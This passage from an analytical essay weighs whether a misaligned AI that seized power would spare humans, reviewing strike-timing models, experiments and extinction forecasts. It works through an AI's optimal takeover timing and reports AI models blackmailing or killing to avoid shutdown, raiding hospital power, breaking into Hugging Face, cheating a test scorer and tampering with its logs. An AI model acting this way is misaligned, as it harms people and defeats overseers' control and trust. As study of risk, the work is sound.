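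Waiting also has risks for the AI, because people might discover its aims, retrain it or build a rival. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its opportunity to strike. If it struck today, its machines would have a 30 percent chance of surviving the loss of human workers, and automation raises that chance by 20 percentage points a year until it reaches 100 percent.

| Years of waiting | Chance it can still strike | Chance its machines keep running | Chance of lasting success |
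|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 86% | 90% | 77% |
| 4 | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 77% | 100% | 77% |

The best strategy for this AI is to wait four years. If it had more than a 40 percent chance each year of losing the opportunity, its best strategy would be to attack at once, even though that attack would have a 70 percent chance of failing. So the AIs most likely to attack too early are those that expect their developers to replace them soon and those that underestimate how much they still need people.

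A premature attack is probably the most likely way for civilization to collapse while some humans survive. The AI could destroy enough of society to kill billions, then stop working because nobody was running the power stations. Scattered survivors would live on a damaged planet, but they would not face a superintelligence. By Greenblatt's definitions, this wouldn't be a takeover, since the AI would not have kept effectively all power.

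If 800,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, restoring the present population would take more than 900 years. According to the RAND report, a group that small would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if the population were viable. The survivors might also eventually build another AI.

The more of the economy machines can run, the less likely an AI is to disable itself by destroying society. But automation also removes the protection that workers have while the AI needs them. Until machines can replace them, the AI would do better to take control of a functioning society than to wreck it, so its victory might at first disempower people but kill very few.

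The AI's dependence on human industry therefore affects whether it would win more than what would happen afterward. Most AIs that attacked too early would lose, so they have little bearing on whether a victorious AI would leave survivors. Those that won and stayed in power would have already stopped needing human industry, or would have kept enough people working until they could do without it. RAND's fourth requirement, if persuasive, is a reason to think a takeover less likely, but a weaker reason to think that a lasting takeover would leave survivors.

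Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and researching AI safety. He rejects shutting down AI development, on the grounds that people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The first three measures could save a great many lives if a weaker AI attacked prematurely and failed, but they would do very little against a superintelligence that had already won. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* considers all other work on resilience meaningless if humanity dies out. That is true if an attack succeeds, but it undervalues preparations that might determine whether 8,000 or 80 million people survive a failed one.

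## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone. Whether a victorious AI would do so also depends on how much it values human lives, and researchers can at least test this in present models. No present system has had the power to kill or spare humanity, so the evidence consists of answers to questions, choices in simulations, and a few incidents in which AIs broke into computers.

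The rival accounts of a misaligned AI predict different behaviour. An AI that cared slightly about people would make small sacrifices to avoid harming them. An indifferent AI would harm them whenever doing so helped with anything else. An AI with an erratic, hostile character would sometimes harm people even when it gained nothing.

### How models value lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The team repeated the questions with the options swapped, then gave each outcome a utility with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that the probability of a model preferring *x* to *y* is

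Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's answers contradicted one another, no set of utilities would predict them well. The fit improved as models grew, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 percent of the time.

To compare lives, the team fitted a curve for the value of *N* units of each good:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

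They then calculated how much of one good the model valued as highly as a given amount of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The team says the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

These preferences are unfair, but they do give lives some weight, since an AI that gave lives none would have no exchange rate for them. They don't show how much the model would give up for anyone, because it gives up nothing by choosing "A". They also predict behaviour only loosely. When models could answer freely, the largest ones picked the outcome they had rated highest a little over 60 percent of the time.

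The shape of the curve may matter more than the exchange rates. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same value. Extending the curve to all of humanity is speculative, but if it held, the first 8,000 people would supply about two fifths of the value of keeping all eight billion, counting from a single survivor (ln 8,000 is about 9, and ln 8,000,000,000 is about 23). An AI with such preferences would have a much stronger reason to preserve a remnant than to spare the billions.

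Larger models in the study mostly disliked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. The larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is a concern if those values are wrong.

### When a model's own aims are at stake

In 2025 Anthropic constructed a hypothetical scenario in which a model could preserve itself by killing a person, and several models chose to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a sign that AIs acquire alien drives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the behaviours Yudkowsky and Soares list are distinctly human. Choosing to kill one person to survive is hard to reconcile with strong care for people, but it is compatible with slight care as well as with indifference. In the same research programme, models blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown. A follow-up,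 *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), reports further cases, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

The simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) distinguishes taking power to survive from taking more than survival requires. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery or take ten from a grid, which they were warned supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarcest setting, all four copies could survive by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other two settings, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

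The researchers ran the simulation 570 times with 11 models, all of them now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never touched the grid, even when that meant running out of power. Four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, with 52 turns between them, raided it an average of 31 times per run when power was scarce and still about 20 times when it was plentiful.

The raids in times of plenty are more revealing, because the copies took energy they didn't need even though this harmed people, much as the argument from indifference predicts. But the tendency was easy to change. When the researchers added messages describing feelings of guilt after a raid and satisfaction after cooperation, Qwen's average number of raids under scarcity fell from 31 to 7.

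Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested how one model trades harm against success. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 252 dilemmas, each of which paired one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms, from short delays to 100 deaths. The model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. From separate questions, the researchers estimated how important it considered each goal (*g*) and how severe it considered each harm (*h*). They then predicted how strongly it would lean towards doing the harm:

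lean ≈ *α* + *β*₁*g* − *β*₂*h*

This formula explained about 56 percent of the variation in dilemmas that were not used to fit it. It does not rule out any harm absolutely. A worse harm makes the model more reluctant, but a sufficiently important goal can outweigh it, as it would for an AI with limited care.

Jaipersaud and Creager also presented 94 of the dilemmas in more realistic ways.

| How the model met the dilemma | Share of runs ending in the harmful act |
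|---|---|
| In a short story, answering in a sentence | 48% |
| In the same story, answering with a command to a software tool | 74% |
| In a simulated mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45% |
| In the mailbox, with the option left to infer | 25% |
| In the mailbox, with the facts left to find as well | 3% |

The last figure, a low rate of harm, is weak evidence of restraint. In the other runs, the model refused to do the harm only about 13 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time it never resolved the dilemma. A superintelligence would be able to resolve it. The percentages also mix trivial harms with lethal ones, so they don't show how often the model would kill.

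### Simulated nuclear crises

Greenblatt expects an AI that cares slightly about humans to save fewer of them during a fight than after it. The closest experimental evidence comes from wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

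Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents built into the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of games without a deadline, but in every game with a deadline.

No model ever chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the enemy, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. These results count somewhat against Barnett's expectation that AIs would settle with humans, since the models kept fighting when they could have compromised. However, they were facing equals and had been instructed to play leaders in a crisis.

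Nothing in the games suggests hatred of people. GPT-5.2 justified one of its strikes on the grounds that it would hit only military targets. The models treated mass death as an acceptable means to victory but usually stopped short of the worst option. They may care about human life, but too little to hold back when they might lose. Or they may have been skilfully imitating Cold War strategists, since they had no reason to think that anyone would die.

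### Models that turn hostile

The best evidence for an erratic, hostile AI comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, attributes it to patterns inside the model that represent characters. A "toxic persona" had an especially strong effect. The team could make the model behave worse by strengthening such patterns, or better by weakening them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened such patterns in well-behaved models and made them misbehave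 up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a training collection for the origin of these characters and found stories about villains and domination.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concludes instead that the helpful assistant had fallen apart, rather than given way to a villain, in models that had learned to write insecure code. Its researchers had models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but some got the highest possible score for loyalty, authority or purity. None of the characters' answers matched those of the models that had learned to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly describes emergent misalignment as an erosion of safety training.

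The difference would matter after a takeover, because an AI playing a villain might want people to suffer, or might keep them alive to rule over them. An AI whose character had become incoherent would be closer to Levin's irrational attacker.

OpenAI's researchers also found that a little harmless training, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the effect. If a little training can make a model hostile and a little more can change it back, neither disposition can be very deep. But retraining would not help people living under an AI that no longer let anyone retrain it.

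### The attack on Hugging Face

Simulations do not settle what an AI wants when its actions have real victims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder initially reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test.

Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat. They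 then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs.

The agents harmed a company because it stood between them and a better score. The argument from indifference predicts this behaviour, though here it was on a small scale and with no lives at stake. But only about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which makes any account of the agents' motives less certain.

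### Whether kind words are evidence of care

Outside these tests, most people meet a patient assistant that seems to wish them well. In 2023 a reader asked Soares why this wasn't significant evidence against his view. He replied that a model's ability to predict how a caring person sounds is little evidence that whatever produces the words also cares. Even if it did care about something, he expected that to correlate only roughly with what people value, and the correlation to break down once a powerful AI pursued it to extremes.

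He and Yudkowsky later added that an AI's claim to be friendly tells us little because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". The argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that an AI cares about people, which is Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that an AI's own care would keep humans alive. If training makes 99 percent of caring AIs and 95 percent of uncaring ones speak kindly, hearing kind words raises the chance only to

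0.35 × 0.99 / (0.35 × 0.99 + 0.65 × 0.95) ≈ 36%

Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could discredit anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a great deal about what coworkers are like and nobody selected this one for appearing generous. But it does show that sceptics who think a model's kind words may be role-play should accept that a fine-tuned model's villainous speech may be role-play too. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic argues that models in its own tests may be repeating science fiction in which AIs rebel against being switched off.

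Nesov suggests that AIs could pick up real regard for humans from human writing. There is some evidence that training data influences AIs' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.

Human culture includes respect for others, but also the villains that Vetter's team found and a long record of people mistreating those they considered inferior. An AI could learn any of this. Its conduct would be better evidence than its words, especially if it gave something up by acting that way, had not been trained to do so, and believed that nobody was watching. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to rob the hospitals meets the first condition, though only in simulation, but probably not the second, since its developers train it to avoid harming people.

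### Whether predictions of certain extinction can be tested

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that, in making the case for extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions only about future superintelligences, so nothing anyone observes today could prove them wrong. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, yet hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, arguing that when the evidence looks unfavourable, the two say their theory was compatible with it all along.

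Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made two main replies. One reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI is capable enough to carry it out, so a logical argument can be a reasonable warning before there is any data. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The other reply was that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster by having selfish preferences that other people don't share.

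The objection is a strong argument against being nearly certain of extinction. Someone who thinks that no behaviour of present AIs could count against extinction has little basis for putting its probability at 99 percent. But the objection doesn't make extinction unlikely, because the prediction that a victorious AI would spare people is equally untested. Parts of the dispute can be tested, such as whether models keep their regard for people as they become more capable. One such test found that larger models tend to dislike coercive power, and it could have found the opposite.

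Barnett and his colleagues also expect AIs to pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, which would let developers find and correct problems as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all of this testing happens before an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, and that the lessons must hold the first time an AI is that strong.

If testing works as Barnett hopes, it will make takeovers rarer. But the AIs that took over anyway would mostly be those whose real aims the tests had failed to reveal. Good behaviour under testing would then be least informative about the AIs with the power to decide whether humanity survived.

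## What forecasters and surveys say about extinction and survival

Nobody has observed how an AI treats people after defeating them, so any estimate of people's chances of survival is a guess. Many people have published estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone, but few have estimated how likely people are to survive if an AI takes over.

### Two different probabilities

The overall chance that AI causes extinction combines several others:

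P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction after takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

The last term covers disasters such as a war that humans fight with weapons an AI designed.

Christiano's 2023 estimate of the chance that most humans die can be correctly reported as 11, 20 or 50 percent, depending on what is counted. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 percent, so he thought a takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing most people. He added 9 percent for most humans dying from other causes around the time powerful AI arrives, which brings the total to 20 percent. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* he also said that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was more like 50 percent than 99, but neither this nor any of his other figures is an estimate of extinction.

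*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of extinction is not informative without a time limit and a list of assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two estimates that are hard to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could still be lower than Irving's if he thinks regulation is likely.

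### Greenblatt's calculation

Few people have broken their estimates of the chance of extinction after a takeover into steps that others can check. Greenblatt did so in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, starting with deaths from industrial expansion.

He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from a deal with someone else. He initially estimates a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68 percent chance that people have adequate protection, which he rounds to 70 percent.

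He then lowers the 20 percent to 15, because he sees a 30 percent chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for humans. That raises the chance of adequate protection to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 percent, leaving a 28 percent chance of inadequate protection. After allowing for AIs that may not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

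Two other causes of extinction remain. He gives 4 percent to an active wish to kill or alter people. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives the struggle for power a 5 percent chance of doing so. If each applies to the worlds that the others spare, the total is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt rounds this to 25 percent. He expects 35 percent of people to die in the other 75 percent of cases, so the average death toll is 25 + (0.75 × 35) ≈ 51 percent of humanity.

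Greenblatt assigns 25 percentage points to scenarios where expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and 10 of those points go to outcomes where some people survive. He doesn't explain why they would, though he agrees that AIs with no reason to keep people alive would leave no survivors. He may have in mind an AI that cares just enough to keep a few people in a shelter. If all 25 points went to extinction, his total for extinction would be 32 percent.

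The table shows how other changes affect the total. The middle column keeps the proportion of survivors implied by Greenblatt's figures, and the last column shows the total if expansion kills everyone whenever it kills a large fraction of people.

| Change to Greenblatt's figures | Extinction, some survive expansion | Extinction, none survive it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 32% |
| Active wish to kill: 4% becomes 8% | 26% | 34% |
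| Fight kills everyone: 5% becomes 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Motive not enough: 15% becomes 30% | 29% | 42% |
| Protection only from the AI's own care: 35% | 41% | 62% |
| Slight motive exists: 85% becomes 15% | 52% | 80% |

Doubling the danger from the fight or from hostile AIs adds at most five points. The chance that the AI has a slight motive matters far more, partly because people disagree about it so much. The fifth row uses Greenblatt's estimate of how often the AI's care alone would keep humans alive. It gives the result for someone who agrees with him about AI preferences but expects nothing from aliens or distant civilisations.

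The last row comes from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes who put the chance of even a little care at 10 to 15 percent at most. The commenter gave about 1 percent to preferences the AI acquired in training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. Someone could agree with Greenblatt about wars and hostile AIs and still come much closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares by changing only this figure.

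### His earlier estimates

Greenblatt's estimate has changed over time. In a comment under Soares's 2023 post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover. If it killed that many, he gave a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply about a 33 percent chance of extinction after a takeover.

Another commenter asked why the first figure was so high when Greenblatt had given so many reasons to expect survivors. Greenblatt answered that he now felt it was nearer a third, and called his probabilities "very rough". He also edited the original comment to say that mass death and extinction seemed notably less likely to him than before. In the edit, he gave a 40 percent chance that more than half of humanity dies and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent die. If the two-thirds still applied, extinction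 would be about 13 percent likely.

The 25 percent in his later notes is almost twice that. Definitions may account for part of the increase, since only the notes' definition of extinction includes an AI letting people live out their lives but preventing further births. The rest is a change of opinion. No new observation of a takeover prompted any of these revisions, so their size gives a rough idea of how uncertain each figure is.

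### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest attempt to forecast extinction separately from lesser disasters took place in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts for a four-month tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to predict accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

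The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer. Superforecasters gave a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1 percent chance of extinction, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). The median forecasts for three causes were as follows.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
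|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive. Experts also thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to kill almost everyone, and that a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens was even more likely to do so. Both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 survivors.

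The last column is only a rough guide to what any of them believed, because the ratio of a group's two medians need not match any member's own ratio. It also differs from the chance of extinction after a takeover, because an AI could take over and kill fewer than 10 percent of people, which wouldn't be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, or it could cause a catastrophe and then lose.

A question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the forecasting website Metaculus, is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95 percent or more. In October 2024, forecasters put the chance at 65 percent, compared with 8 percent for a biological catastrophe and 5 percent for a nuclear one.

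These forecasts agree with the tournament that AI disasters are more likely to be total, but the AI figure has been very unstable. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, it fell from 57 percent in December 2024 (230 forecasters) to 30 percent in November 2025 (309 forecasters). No AI catastrophe occurred in that time that could have shown which figure was closer. Even a death toll of 95 percent would leave about 400 million people, so none of these is a forecast of literal extinction.

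### Surveys since 2024

The AI researcher survey that journalists quote most often doesn't separate extinction from survival without power. The research group AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent, and a mean of 18.3 percent, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. The median had been 5 percent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave it at least a 25 percent chance.

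A researcher who was sure that AI would kill everyone and one who was sure that it would take over but spare everyone could both answer 100 percent. The survey is evidence that many researchers take very bad outcomes seriously, but its answers can't be used to separate the probability of extinction from that of a takeover with survivors.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2 percent if it is still only a capable assistant by then. In the faster scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause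 at 15 percent. The institute's summary gives no figure for extinction and doesn't estimate how many people would survive such a catastrophe.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum opened on 30 December 2025, separates mass death from disempowerment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) The median estimates were a 15 percent chance of mass loss of life if somebody builds AGI and a 15 percent chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. Taken at face value, these figures imply that most people would survive in half of the bad outcomes, which is close to Christiano's view. But only 12 people answered the first question, and between five and seven answered the second.

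The polls are more informative about what people mean by "doom". Participants chose the mildest outcome they would call doom from a scale that included a thousand people living on a space station forever and a bloodless takeover in which human welfare improved rapidly. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant put mass death at 15 percent and disempowerment at 60 percent, so counting disempowerment as doom would raise that person's probability of doom severalfold.

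In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). For AI escaping human control, the figure was 63 percent. Both figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of probability.

The next table compares the main estimates. A blank condition means the estimate includes the chance of the disaster happening.

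| Source and date | What counts | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, first comment on a 2023 post | Everyone killed | AI takeover | 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised comment | Over 99% killed | AI takeover | 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dead within 300 years | AI takeover | 25% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions dead | AI takeover | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Everyone dead, or a tiny captive remnant | Superintelligence arrives | 29% |
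| Metaculus, November 2025 | At least 95% dead | AI catastrophe | 30% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 5,000 or fewer alive, by 2100 | | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 5,000 or fewer alive, by 2100 | | 3% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | | 10% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025 | Mass loss of life | Somebody builds AGI | 15% |
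| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% dead within five years, by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone killed within ten years | | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction, no time limit | | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction within three years | No regulation or slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent includes the chance of a takeover, while Greenblatt's 25 percent assumes one, so Greenblatt's higher figure doesn't mean he is more pessimistic.

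### Who answered, and how they were asked

The choice of respondents can change the result more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk, which adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, though the Harvard survey also used slightly different wording and took place more than two years later.

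Experts on AI safety may also be a selected group. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, gave them memos defending those ideas, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

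Interviews with employees have a similar weakness. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges finding people through its own contacts and overrepresenting safety team members.

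AI Impacts surveyed a wider group. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. In 2023, at least 95 percent of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which rejects the suggestion that only a handful did. Researchers who ignored the invitation may still have had different views. Those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used.

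*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could raise or lower the estimates, since someone who expects very capable AI might expect large benefits, great danger or both.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing. Their answers about extinction, which is harder to imagine, are unlikely to be more consistent.

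Forecasters usually earn trust by being right many times, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. The tournament's participants do have a record on AI progress, which is poor. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July of that year. That is a reason to distrust their low estimates of the chance that AI might soon become dangerous. It gives much less reason to distrust their estimates of how many people would survive, because someone can underestimate an AI's mathematical ability and still be right about whether it would care for humans.

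Even Hinton, who accepted a figure much like Hubinger's, said, according to International Business Times, that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Decades of further forecasting wouldn't help much, because predictions about what would follow a takeover can't be tested unless one happens.

None of the surveys in the table asked a large group of experts what would happen to people if misaligned AIs took over. The only estimates that assume such a takeover come from Greenblatt and Christiano, who discussed the question with each other's critics on the same forum and described their own numbers as guesses. Greenblatt's calculation is still more useful than most survey results because it lists its reasons separately. A reader who rejects the 85 percent figure can replace it and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with a survey median of 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment.
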